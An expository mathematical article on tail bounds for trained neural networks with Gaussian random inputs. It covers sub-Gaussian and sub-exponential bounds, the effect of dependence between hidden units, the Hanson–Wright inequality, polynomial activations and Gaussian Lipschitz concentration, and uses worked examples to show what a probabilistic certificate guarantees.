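# Tail bounds for neural networks with Gaussian inputs, and the guarantees they give about a trained classifier's output

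## A fixed network with random inputs

A tail bound is an upper limit on the probability that a random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount or more. Once a neural network has been trained as a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, its weights are fixed. Its inputs still vary randomly because of sensor noise or measurement error, so its output varies too. If the inputs follow a known distribution, particularly a normal (Gaussian) one, it is often possible to prove a limit on how often the output falls outside a chosen range, without running the network on any examples. The proofs use concentration inequalities, theorems that limit how likely a function of many random variables is to be far from its average.

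Input noise can cause classification errors even when no adversary has chosen it. Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, cite earlier experiments in which small uniform noise raised error rates to well over 10% on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images.

### The network and its inputs

The simplest network for which the question is interesting has one hidden layer:

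f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to m.

The input x is a vector of d real numbers. Each of the m hidden units has a weight vector wᵢ and a scalar bias bᵢ. The unit computes the pre-activation wᵢ·x + bᵢ and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function φ to it. The result is the unit's feature, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the features. Three activation functions recur below: the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z); the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z), which stays between −1 and 1; and the square, z², which is rare in practice but useful in theory because the square of a normal variable has heavier tails than the variable itself.

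A classifier has one such output, called a score, for each class and chooses the class with the largest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival. The decision stays the same as long as the margin over every rival is positive. In their classification example, Anderson and Sojoudi take a clean input, note its class, add random noise and ask how likely the margin is to stay at or above zero. When all the scores use the same features, a margin is also a weighted sum of those features, with the difference of the two classes' weights in place of aᵢ. Any result proved for f therefore also holds for margins.

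A random vector x is Gaussian if x = μ + Az, where μ is a fixed vector, A is a fixed matrix, and the coordinates of z are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The vector z is called a standard Gaussian vector. Most of the theory relies on the fact that any weighted sum of the coordinates of a Gaussian vector is normal. If x is standard, w·x has mean 0 and variance |w|², the squared length of w. Every pre-activation in the first layer is therefore exactly normal, and normality is lost only when the activation function is applied. We can assume that the input is standard without loss of generality, because replacing each first-layer weight vector wᵢ with Aᵀwᵢ and each bias bᵢ with bᵢ + wᵢ·μ accounts for μ and A.

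### Random inputs versus random weights

Most theorems about Gaussian distributions and neural networks cover a different case, in which the input is fixed and the weights are random, as they are just before training starts. In *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) use the same one-hidden-layer formula (plus a constant), but they draw all the weights and biases independently from normal distributions, with the variance of each aᵢ proportional to 1/m. At a fixed x, the output is then essentially a sum of m independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to normal when m is large.

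Neal proved this for one hidden layer in 1996. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026) describes how later work extended the result to deep networks, then established explicit rates of convergence, and then allowed weights that are not normally distributed. The rates are still improving. For polynomial activation functions, Wiederhold and colleagues prove that the gap between the network and its Gaussian limit shrinks like 1/√m, uniformly over any closed and bounded set of inputs.

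These results describe the population of networks that random initialisation could produce. A trained network has fixed weights, which training has made depend on one another, and only its input x is random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use two terms from statistical physics for this distinction, calling an average over inputs for one particular network "quenched" and an average over the choice of weights "annealed".

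A bound for random weights and inputs also gives some information about fixed networks. Suppose that, with both random, the output leaves its band with probability at most ε. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction √ε of networks fail on more than a fraction √ε of inputs. For ε = 10⁻⁶, at most one in a thousand freshly initialised networks fails on more than one input in a thousand. But the owner of one network cannot tell from this whether it is an exception, and the bound does not cover the network after training, because its weights are no longer a random draw from the initial distribution.

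### Why the features are dependent

The central limit theorem applied above because the m terms were independent. With fixed weights, the terms are usually dependent, even when the coordinates of x are independent, because every unit receives the same x. If w₁ and w₂ point in nearly the same direction, an input that makes one pre-activation large makes the other large too. For a standard Gaussian x, the covariance of wᵢ·x and wⱼ·x is wᵢ·wⱼ, and since the two are jointly normal, they are independent if and only if that inner product is zero. At most d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can be mutually orthogonal, so if a network has more hidden units than input coordinates and no zero weight vectors, some of its pre-activations must be dependent.

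*Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) follows the characteristic function of each unit (the Fourier transform of its probability density) through the network and multiplies the units' characteristic functions together at the end. The product is correct only if the units are independent, an assumption that Wang and Tsiotras, who is an author of both papers, later pointed out in *BaB-prob* (2025). Pilipovsky and colleagues' first experiment used networks with two inputs and ten hidden units, which cannot all be independent. In one trial their method put the probability of a safe output at 23.6%, against 27.9% from brute-force sampling. They attribute such errors to numerical resolution, but their average error stayed between about 0.021 and 0.026 when they made one of the numerical steps ten times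 finer, as one would expect if part of the error came from the independence assumption. An error of a few percentage points may be tolerable when the target is 95%, but it makes the estimate useless when the target is one failure in a million. The estimate is also not a bound, because it can fall on either side of the true probability.

In principle, one can account for the dependence exactly. Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, start from the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off. For a fixed on/off pattern, the network is a linear function of x plus a constant. The output for a Gaussian input is therefore a mixture of truncated normal distributions, one for each pattern, and each one's weight is the probability that a set of correlated normal variables has the signs that pattern requires. However, the number of patterns can reach 2ᵐ, which is more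 than 10³⁰ for 100 units. Chaudhari and Moura's algorithm looks for the most probable patterns. This is a sensible approximation, but the patterns it leaves out may be the ones that produce extreme outputs. A tail bound doesn't give the exact distribution, but it limits the probability of extreme outputs and can be computed.

### What a certificate contains

Wang and Tsiotras put the general problem in one line. Given a network f, a random input X with a known distribution, a set of acceptable outputs and a threshold, decide whether

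P(f(X) is acceptable) ≥ 1 − δ.

(They write η for the right-hand side.) A certificate is a proof of this inequality, and its scope is exactly what the inequality mentions.

The certificate covers one network with its exact weights, so even slight retraining requires a new proof. Its probability refers to draws from one input distribution. If that distribution is a single photograph plus Gaussian noise, the certificate covers only that photograph. The acceptable outputs form a band, which may be open on one side, as with "margin above zero". The failure probability δ limits how often the output leaves the band, but the certificate doesn't show which inputs cause this. Someone who can choose the inputs may choose only those that do. Anderson and Sojoudi warn that high-probability certificates may fail completely against an adversary, and they want random and adversarial inputs studied with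 separate methods.

*[DeepGOF] Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) has all four parts. It concerns a neural network that tests whether a logistic risk model, a formula for the probability of some event, fits its data. The input is a fixed signal of strength t plus Gaussian noise, and the aim is to prove that the test detects the signal at least 95% of the time, so the allowed failure probability δ is 0.05. The proof assigns half of δ to the network's 3,200 internal units, each of which gets a range of 4.47 standard deviations. By the union bound, the probability that at least one range fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, which is 0.025. The other half of δ covers the tail of a linear lower bound on the final output. The paper uses sampling only as a check.

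Wang and Tsiotras call a method sound if every inequality it declares true is true, and complete if it finds every true inequality. Tail bounds are sound but far from complete. When a tail bound fails to certify a network, the network may be unsafe or the bound may be loose, and we cannot tell which from the calculation alone.

The older, stricter kind of verification requires every input in some set to give an acceptable output. Gaussian inputs are hard to handle this way because they have no largest value. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) gives this as a reason for working with probabilities. A ReLU network's output typically grows without limit as x moves far enough in some direction. When it does, no finite band contains the output for every x, so it is more useful to ask how likely the output is to fall outside a given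 band.

### Testing, and the 3/N rule

The obvious alternative to a proof is to test the network on N inputs drawn independently from the distribution. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N. So N tests without a failure support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/N. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/N rule, which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons who were reporting zero complications in their own series of operations.

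For moderate failure rates, this test is hard to improve on. Three thousand runs without a failure support a rate below one in a thousand, a computer can generate that many Gaussian inputs almost instantly, and the method works for any network. But the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/δ, so a δ of 10⁻⁹ takes three billion runs without a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the true probability is well below 1/N, the observed frequency is almost always zero, so the test can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

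Whether such small probabilities matter depends on how often the system runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make low-probability outputs eventually certain. At 95% confidence, ten million tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of three in ten million, or about 300 failures in a billion uses. A tail bound can reach far smaller probabilities, the amount of computation it needs does not depend on δ, and it does not need the 95% qualification. Neither guarantee holds if the inputs met in use do not follow the assumed distribution.

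### Three networks with the same mean

A small example for comparing the bounds has 100 ReLU units with every aᵢ equal to 0.1, no biases, weight vectors of length 1, and a standard Gaussian input with at least 100 coordinates. Each pre-activation is then a standard normal variable g, and the mean of max(0, g) is 1/√(2π), about 0.399, so the mean output is 100 × 0.1 × 0.399 = 3.99. This holds for any directions of the weight vectors, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not the terms are independent.

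The three cases differ only in those directions.

| Case | wᵢ·wⱼ for each pair | Pre-activations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (orthogonal) | 100 independent standard normal variables |
| B | 1 (identical) | the same standard normal variable g in every unit |
| C | 0.1 | √0.1·u + √0.9·vᵢ, with u common to all units and a separate vᵢ for each |

In case C, u and the vᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Each unit's pre-activation depends mostly on its own vᵢ and slightly on the shared u.

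In case B, the output is 10·max(0, g), so it exceeds its mean by more than 4 when it is above 7.99, or equivalently when g is above 0.799. This happens for about 21% of inputs. It is far less likely in case A, where a hundred independent features would have to be large together, and case C lies somewhere between. Each individual feature has the same distribution in all three cases, so a bound that uses only those individual distributions must also hold for case B. The bound must therefore be 21% or more, even for the network in case A.

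## Adding up the tails of single units

Each pre-activation is exactly normal, so the distribution of a single feature is easy to work out. We can therefore try to bound the tail of each feature and combine these bounds into one on the output. One rule for combining them requires the features to be independent, and another allows any dependence between them. For the 100-unit ReLU networks above and a deviation of t = 4, the rule that requires independence gives a bound of 0.0003, and the other gives 0.92.

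### From Markov's inequality to sub-Gaussian variables

Markov's inequality applies to any random variable X that is never negative. For t > 0,

P(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X]/t,

where E[X] is the mean. If X reached t more often than this, those cases alone would push the mean above E[X]. The output of the 100-unit network is never negative and has mean 3.99, so it reaches 7.99 with probability at most 3.99/7.99, or about 0.5. This is true in all three cases, A to C, but it isn't very useful.

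Chernoff's method gets much more out of the same inequality by applying it to an exponential. For any λ > 0, X − E[X] is at least t exactly when exp(λ(X − E[X])) is at least exp(λt), so

P(X − E[X] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt) · E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))].

The last factor, as a function of λ, is the moment generating function of the deviation. Since the inequality holds for every positive λ, we can choose the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, calls this the exponential moment method and credits Sergei Bernstein with pioneering it.

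For a normal variable with variance σ², the moment generating function of the deviation is exp(λ²σ²/2). The exponent −λt + λ²σ²/2 is smallest at λ = t/σ², which gives the bound exp(−t²/(2σ²)). The calculation would work equally well if the moment generating function were smaller than that of a normal variable, and this suggests a definition. X is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if

E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ.

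Every such variable satisfies P(X − E[X] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2σ²)). Negative values of λ give the same bound for the lower tail, so the two-sided bound is twice as large.

Textbooks often define sub-Gaussian variables differently, for example by requiring E[exp(X²/K²)] ≤ 2 for some K. Vershynin proves that, for variables with mean zero, the definitions agree up to constant factors. Those factors matter here because a certificate must state a numerical bound. A standard normal variable has variance proxy 1, but the smallest K that works for it is √(8/3), about 1.63. The definition by moment generating function gives the exact normal bound, so it is better for certificates.

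### ReLU, tanh and the square

Let g be a standard normal pre-activation and write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The ReLU feature max(0, g) is zero half the time, and completing the square takes care of the other half:

E[exp(λ max(0, g))] = 1/2 + exp(λ²/2)Φ(λ).

The mean of the feature is 1/√(2π), so it has variance proxy 1 if

½exp(−λ²/2) + Φ(λ) ≤ exp(λ/√(2π)) for every λ.

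Both sides equal 1 at λ = 0. For positive λ, the slope of the left side is at most 1/√(2π) and the slope of the right side is at least 1/√(2π), so the inequality holds. As λ goes from 0 down to about −0.8, the left side falls faster than the right. Below −0.8, the left side is at most exp(−λ²/2), which is smaller than the right side.

The proxy can't be below 1, because the feature has the same tail as g above zero. The feature's variance is only 0.341, so the proxy is almost three times as large. For a weight vector of length |w|, the proxy is |w|². The Lipschitz bound in the next section implies that adding a bias doesn't raise it.

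For tanh, we need only that its values lie between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma gives any variable X with values in an interval [a, b] a variance proxy of (b − a)²/4, which is 1 for tanh. The proof uses the logarithm of the moment generating function of X − E[X], as a function of λ. This logarithm and its first derivative are both zero at λ = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution on the same interval, and no variable confined to [a, b] has a variance above (b − a)²/4. Integrating twice therefore bounds the logarithm by λ²(b − a)²/8, as the variance proxy requires. The lemma doesn't depend on the pre-activation's distribution, so the proxy stays at 1 however long the weight vector is.

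The square of a standard normal variable Z has no finite variance proxy, because its moment generating function E[exp(λZ²)] is (1 − 2λ)^(−1/2) for λ < 1/2 and infinite for λ ≥ 1/2. Z² exceeds t when |Z| exceeds √t, so its tail probability falls roughly like exp(−t/2), far more slowly than any normal tail.

Z² is, however, sub-exponential. A variable X is sub-exponential if, for some K, E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(K²λ²) whenever |λ| ≤ 1/K. The bound has the same form as for a sub-Gaussian variable but holds only for small λ. Vershynin shows that the product of two sub-Gaussian variables is sub-exponential, even if they are dependent. This covers gated units, which multiply two pre-activations and are much more common than units that square one.

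### Independent features

If the features Xᵢ are independent and have variance proxies σᵢ², the moment generating function of Σ aᵢXᵢ is the product of those of the separate terms. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the sum is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy Σ aᵢ²σᵢ², and

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2 Σ aᵢ²σᵢ²)).

When each term is bounded, this is Hoeffding's inequality. For a tanh network with independent features it gives exp(−t²/(2 Σ aᵢ²)).

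In case A, the 100 pre-activations are independent, every aᵢ is 0.1 and every proxy is 1. The sum has proxy 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the probability that it exceeds its mean by 4 or more is at most exp(−8), about 0.0003.

This bound is valid but loose, since the true probability is close to 10⁻⁹. Using the exact moment generating function of the ReLU feature in Chernoff's method, instead of the variance proxy, lowers the bound to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Most of the looseness in the original bound comes from using a variance proxy of 1 for a variable whose variance is 0.341.

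The central limit theorem can't replace this calculation. A sum of 100 independent features is close to normal, but a guarantee requires a bound on the approximation error. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the error is at most a constant times ρ/√m, where ρ depends on the distribution of the terms and is at least 1. Vershynin puts the best known constant at about 0.47. With 100 units, the guarantee is therefore accurate to within about 0.05 at best, which is far too coarse to certify a probability of 0.0003.

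Activation functions don't have to be smooth for independent features to concentrate. Fresen (2018), in *Variations and extensions of the Gaussian concentration inequality*, considers sums of functions that each depend on a single coordinate, as in case A. A function such as √|z| has infinite slope at zero but grows slowly. Fresen splits each such function into a better-behaved part and a bounded part, then applies a form of Gaussian concentration to the first and Hoeffding's inequality to the second.

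### Features with any dependence

Without independence we can't multiply the moment generating functions, but the exponential function is convex, and that is enough for a weaker bound. Let s = Σ |aᵢ|σᵢ, leaving out any terms that are zero, and give unit i the weight pᵢ = |aᵢ|σᵢ/s. These weights add up to 1, and the deviation of the output is a weighted average:

f − E[f] = Σ pᵢYᵢ, where Yᵢ = aᵢ(Xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])/pᵢ.

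Each Yᵢ has variance proxy aᵢ²σᵢ²/pᵢ² = s². By convexity, the exponential of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the exponentials, so

E[exp(λ Σ pᵢYᵢ)] ≤ Σ pᵢ E[exp(λYᵢ)] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2).

None of these steps uses independence, so the output is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy (Σ |aᵢ|σᵢ)² whether or not the features are independent. The square roots of the features' variance proxies add in this general bound. When the features are independent, the variance proxies themselves add. Vershynin gives the general bound as an exercise, stated as a triangle inequality.

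For the 100-unit network, s = 100 × 0.1 = 10, so the variance proxy s² is 100 and the bound at t = 4 is exp(−16/200), or about 0.92.

| Case | True probability of exceeding the mean by 4 | Bound assuming independence | Bound for any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (orthogonal) | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.0003 | 0.92 |
| B (identical) | 0.21 | 0.0003 (false) | 0.92 |
| C (inner products of 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.0003 (false) | 0.92 |

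In case B, someone who assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of at most one in 3,000, when the true rate is one in five. The calculation would not reveal the mistake, because every step after the assumption of independence is correct.

Case C is more worrying because the dependence is easy to overlook. The pre-activations have pairwise correlations of only 0.1, which would be barely visible in a scatter plot of any two of them. But when the shared variable u is large, all 100 units tend to rise together. Integrating numerically over u gives a true probability of about 0.022, more than 60 times the supposed upper limit. The variance of the output is also higher, at 2.9 compared with 0.34 in case A, and nearly all of the difference comes from the 4,950 small covariances between pairs.

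The bound for any dependence holds in all three cases, but a value of 0.92 is barely useful. The bound becomes useful only at larger deviations. At t = 40 it gives 0.0003, while the true probability in case B is about five in a million. For the same failure probability, its band must be ten times as wide as the independent bound's. In general the band can be up to √m times as wide, and it reaches √m when all the |aᵢ|σᵢ are equal. For 10,000 similar units the factor is 100.

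The bound also misses any cancellation, because it uses only the absolute values of the output weights. Suppose that in case B half of the output weights were 0.1 and the other half −0.1. The output would be zero for every input, but the bound at t = 4 would still be 0.92. A margin is a difference between two scores, so it usually has weights of both signs. Assuming independence would be harmless in this example, because the resulting bound, exp(−8), is still above the true probability of zero. Whether the assumption is safe therefore depends on the signs of the output weights as well as the directions of the weight vectors.

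We can use both rules together when the input is standard Gaussian and the units fall into groups whose weight vectors are orthogonal to those of every other group, because the groups are then independent. This happens, for instance, when a layer applies its filters to patches of an image that don't overlap. We add the square roots of the proxies within each group, square each total, and add the squares. For ten groups of ten identical units, each group has proxy (10 × 0.1)² = 1, the total is 10, and the bound at t = 4 is exp(−0.8), about 0.45. In most trained networks, though, there is no reason to expect the weight vectors to form orthogonal groups.

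### Bernstein's inequality for squared units

Now replace the ReLU with the square and keep the features independent. Bernstein's inequality is the counterpart of Hoeffding's for sub-exponential terms. In Vershynin's version, independent mean-zero terms Xᵢ with sub-exponential norms Kᵢ satisfy

P(|Σ Xᵢ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c · min(t²/Σ Kᵢ², t/max Kᵢ)),

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the variables. (The sub-exponential norm Kᵢ is the smallest K for which E[exp(|Xᵢ|/K)] ≤ 2.)

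The minimum comes from the limit on λ. For small t, the best λ in Chernoff's method is within the range where the bounds on the moment generating functions hold, and the resulting bound decays like a normal tail. For large t, the best λ would be outside that range, so we use the largest λ allowed, and the exponent grows only in proportion to t. This slower decay is unavoidable, since even a single squared normal variable has an exponential tail. Vershynin remarks that, surprisingly, the exponential part is no worse for the whole sum than for the single term with the heaviest tail.

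The constant c is unspecified, so the inequality can't produce a certificate as it stands. For squares of normal variables we can do the calculation explicitly. Take independent standard normal variables Zᵢ and positive weights aᵢ. The logarithm of the moment generating function of aᵢ(Zᵢ² − 1) is −½ ln(1 − 2λaᵢ) − λaᵢ, and comparing power series shows that this is at most λ²aᵢ²/(1 − 2λaᵢ). Adding up the terms and setting λ = t/(2 Σ aᵢ² + 2t max aᵢ) gives

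P(Σ aᵢ(Zᵢ² − 1) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (4 Σ aᵢ² + 4t max aᵢ)).

With 100 units and every aᵢ equal to 0.1, the mean output is 10 and the bound is exp(−t²/(4 + 0.4t)). The two terms in the denominator are equal at t = 10, where the tail changes from roughly normal to roughly exponential. Because the weights are equal, we can also minimise over λ exactly, which gives exp(−50(ε − ln(1 + ε))) with ε = t/10. This is the usual Chernoff bound for a chi-squared variable, a sum of squares of independent standard normal variables.

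| t | True probability | Exact Chernoff bound | exp(−t²/(4 + 0.4t)) | exp(−t²/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ (false) |
| 20 | 7 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ (false) |

The last column gives the bound we would get if the output, whose variance is 2, were sub-Gaussian with variance proxy 2. At t = 4 this bound is above the true probability, so random sampling at that level would not reveal a problem. At t = 20 it is too small by a factor of more than 10²². Extrapolating a normal tail from moderate deviations to rare ones is therefore a mistake for squared units, even when they are independent.

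### Quadratic forms and the Hanson–Wright inequality

For squared units there is no need to assume independence. A network with square activations and no biases computes

f(x) = Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)² = xᵀMx, where M = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ.

Such an expression is a quadratic form in x. The matrix M accounts for every overlap between the weight vectors, and only the coordinates of x have to be independent.

The Hanson–Wright inequality bounds the tails of quadratic forms. Rudelson and Vershynin (2013), in *Hanson-Wright inequality and sub-gaussian concentration*, state it for a vector x with independent, mean-zero, sub-Gaussian coordinates whose sub-Gaussian norms are at most K (the norm being the constant in the condition E[exp(X²/K²)] ≤ 2 above):

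P(|xᵀMx − E[xᵀMx]| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−c · min(t²/(K⁴‖M‖_F²), t/(K²‖M‖))).

Here ‖M‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and ‖M‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which M stretches a vector. The Frobenius norm controls small deviations, where the tail looks normal, and the operator norm controls large ones, where it is exponential.

The original versions, by Hanson and Wright in 1971 and Wright in 1973, replaced every entry of M with its absolute value before taking the operator norm in the second term. Rudelson and Vershynin point out that this norm can be much larger than that of M. For example, a 100 × 100 orthogonal matrix with entries ±0.1 has operator norm 1, but its matrix of absolute values has operator norm 10, which makes the exponent for large deviations ten times smaller.

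Their proof separates the diagonal terms of the quadratic form from the rest. The diagonal part is a sum of independent sub-exponential variables, so Bernstein's inequality applies. For the off-diagonal part, they choose a random subset of the coordinates and keep only products of one coordinate inside the subset with one outside it. With the inside coordinates held fixed, this is a weighted sum of independent variables. They then compare this sum with one in which normal variables replace the original coordinates, and finish with the moment generating function of Z². The random-subset step is an example of decoupling. Ziemann (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of The Hanson-Wright Inequality*, avoids decoupling and uses only elementary properties of sub-Gaussian variables and the fact that rotating a standard Gaussian vector leaves its distribution unchanged.

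If x itself is standard Gaussian, that last fact makes the proof very short. Rotate the coordinates so that M becomes diagonal. The output is then Σ μₖZₖ², where the μₖ are the eigenvalues of M and the Zₖ are independent standard normal variables. This is the sum we have already bounded, and the argument still works if some of the μₖ are negative. We get an inequality with explicit constants:

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (4‖M‖_F² + 4t‖M‖)).

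When the three example networks use square activations instead of ReLUs, they all have mean output 10, and the results at t = 4 are as follows.

| Case | ‖M‖_F | ‖M‖ | Bound | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| C | 1.41 | 1.09 | 0.53 | 0.04 |

The bounds are loose but valid, and each reflects the dependence in its network. In case C, a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the operator norm by almost eleven, because all 100 weight vectors have a component in the same direction, and these components add up.

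ReLU and tanh features are neither quadratic in x nor independent, so we can't apply the Hanson–Wright inequality to them directly. In *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017) prove a lemma that partially extends it. They multiply a Gaussian vector by a fixed matrix, apply an activation function with bounded slope, and study quadratic forms in the resulting features, such as the squared length of the feature vector. In their application, the Gaussian vector holds random weights and the matrix holds data. The lemma doesn't depend on what the vector and matrix represent, so for a network without biases we can take the vector as the input and the matrix as the trained weights.

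Their bound also has two regimes, and its exponent is inversely proportional to the squared operator norm of the fixed matrix. For the weight matrices in our examples, this squared norm is 1 in case A and 100 in case B, so the bound weakens as the weight vectors line up. The bound's constants are unspecified, so it shows how the tail scales but doesn't give a failure probability.

### Polynomials of higher degree

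Activation functions that grow faster than the square produce even heavier tails. For a standard normal variable Z, |Z|^d exceeds t when |Z| exceeds t^(1/d), which happens with probability roughly exp(−t^(2/d)/2). At t = 1,000 the exponent is −500,000 for d = 1, −500 for d = 2, −50 for d = 3 and about −16 for d = 4.

Chernoff's method breaks down from degree 3 onwards. The mean of exp(λZ³) is infinite for every positive λ, because λz³ eventually outgrows the z²/2 in the normal density. Markov's inequality still works if we apply it to a power instead of an exponential. Write ‖X‖ₚ for (E[|X|^p])^(1/p), where X is the deviation of the polynomial from its mean. Then

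P(|X| ≥ e‖X‖ₚ) ≤ exp(−p) for every p ≥ 1.

If X is a polynomial of degree d in normal variables, ‖X‖ₚ grows no faster than a constant times p^(d/2). Setting t equal to e times this limit and solving for p gives a tail bound of the form exp(−c·t^(2/d)).

Both c and the point where this slow decay begins depend on the coefficients. *Estimates of moments and tails of Gaussian chaoses* (Latała, 2006) determines the tails of sums of products of d different normal variables, up to constants that depend only on d. The coefficients of such a sum form an array with d indices. For each way of dividing the indices into k groups, Latała defines a norm of the array, and the exponent is, up to a constant, the smallest of the quantities (t/norm)^(2/k). When d = 2, the single group gives t² with the Frobenius norm and the two groups give t with the operator norm, which are the two regimes of Hanson–Wright.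 When d = 3, there is a further regime, in t^(2/3). Latała also proves a lower bound of the same form, so no other proof could remove the heavier tails.

A neural network with polynomial activations rarely has this form, because its biases create terms of lower degree and squaring produces terms that repeat a variable. *Concentration inequalities for non-Lipschitz functions with bounded derivatives of higher order* (Adamczak and Wolff, 2013) extends the two-sided estimate to all polynomials in normal variables. It replaces the coefficients with the polynomial's average derivatives of every order from 1 to its degree.

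For example, a single squared unit (Z + b)² with bias b ≥ 1 has average first derivative 2b and second derivative 2, so the exponent is, up to a constant, the smaller of t²/(4b²) and t/2. The tail looks normal until t reaches about 2b² and is exponential after that. A unit with a large bias can therefore seem sub-Gaussian over the whole range that testing covers.

Adamczak and Wolff also prove the upper bound, but not the lower one, for inputs with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates. *Moments of Gaussian chaoses in Banach spaces* (Adamczak, Latała and Meller, 2020) treats vector-valued polynomials, so one inequality could cover the scores of all the classes at once. Neither paper gives values for its constants, which depend on the degree. To certify a particular polynomial network, one would have to work out explicit constants, as we did for the square.

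## One bound for the whole network: the Lipschitz constant

For networks with ReLU or tanh units, there is a limit to how fast the output can change as the input moves. The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for every pair of inputs x and y. If L is finite and x is a standard Gaussian vector, then

P(f(x) − E[f(x)] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²)) for every t > 0.

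This is the Gaussian concentration inequality. It implies that the output is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy L², and applying it to −f gives the same bound for the lower tail. Neither the number of input coordinates nor the number of hidden units appears in the bound.

Ledoux (1997), in *Concentration of Measure and Logarithmic Sobolev Inequalities*, traces the inequality to a theorem in geometry that Borell, and independently Sudakov and Tsirelson, proved in 1974. Textbooks often name it after Tsirelson, Ibragimov and Sudakov, but it appears as Borell's inequality in the lecture notes *Concentration of Measure* (2022).

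### Herbst's argument

The shortest proof with the right constant starts from the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which Leonard Gross proved in 1975. For a standard Gaussian input and any smooth function g,

E[g² ln g²] − E[g²] ln E[g²] ≤ 2E[|∇g|²].

The left side is the entropy of g². It is zero when g² is constant and grows as g² becomes more uneven, so the inequality uses the size of g's gradient to limit how uneven g² can be. Ira Herbst noticed, in an unpublished letter to Gross, that the inequality leads to tail bounds. Ledoux reconstructs the argument.

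Let H(λ) = E[exp(λf)] and put g = exp(λf/2). Then |∇g|² = (λ²/4)|∇f|² exp(λf), and |∇f| is at most L, so the right side is at most (λ²L²/2)H(λ). The left side is λH′(λ) − H(λ) ln H(λ). Dividing both by λ²H(λ) gives

H′(λ)/(λH(λ)) − ln H(λ)/λ² ≤ L²/2.

The left side is now the derivative of (ln H(λ))/λ, a quotient that tends to E[f] as λ goes to 0. Integrating from 0 to λ gives ln H(λ) ≤ λE[f] + λ²L²/2. So f meets the definition of a sub-Gaussian variable with variance proxy L², and Chernoff's method gives P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²)) for every t ≥ 0.

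A ReLU network has no gradient at inputs where a unit switches on or off. Those inputs have probability zero, and smoothing the network slightly doesn't increase L, so the proof still works.

Gross's inequality does not depend on the dimension because both sides split up by coordinate. The entropy of a function of independent variables is at most the sum of the average entropies from varying one coordinate at a time, and |∇g|² is the sum of the squared partial derivatives, so it is enough to prove the inequality in one dimension. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) proves that case from an older inequality of Stam's, which relates the entropy of a random variable to its Fisher information. *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (2019) counts at least 15 other proofs. Equality holds only when g is the exponential of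 a linear function, up to a constant factor, so for a linear f Herbst's argument gives the moment generating function exactly.

A more elementary proof gives a worse constant. Tikhomirov (2018), in *Superconcentration, and randomized Dvoretzky's theorem for spaces with 1-unconditional bases*, credits this proof to Pisier. If x and y are independent standard Gaussian vectors, the curve x sin θ + y cos θ goes from y to x as θ increases from 0 to π/2. At every angle, the position and the velocity are independent standard Gaussian vectors, so the rate of change of f, given the position, is normal with standard deviation at most L. Applying Jensen's inequality to the exponential of the total change gives a variance proxy of (π/2)²L², which makes the band about 1.57 times as wide.

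### The link to isoperimetry

By the theorem of 1974, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the smallest boundary of all sets with the same Gaussian probability, if we weight the boundary's area by the Gaussian density. A half-space therefore gains probability most slowly when we enlarge it. If a set has probability Φ(a), the points within distance r of it have probability at least Φ(a + r), with equality for half-spaces.

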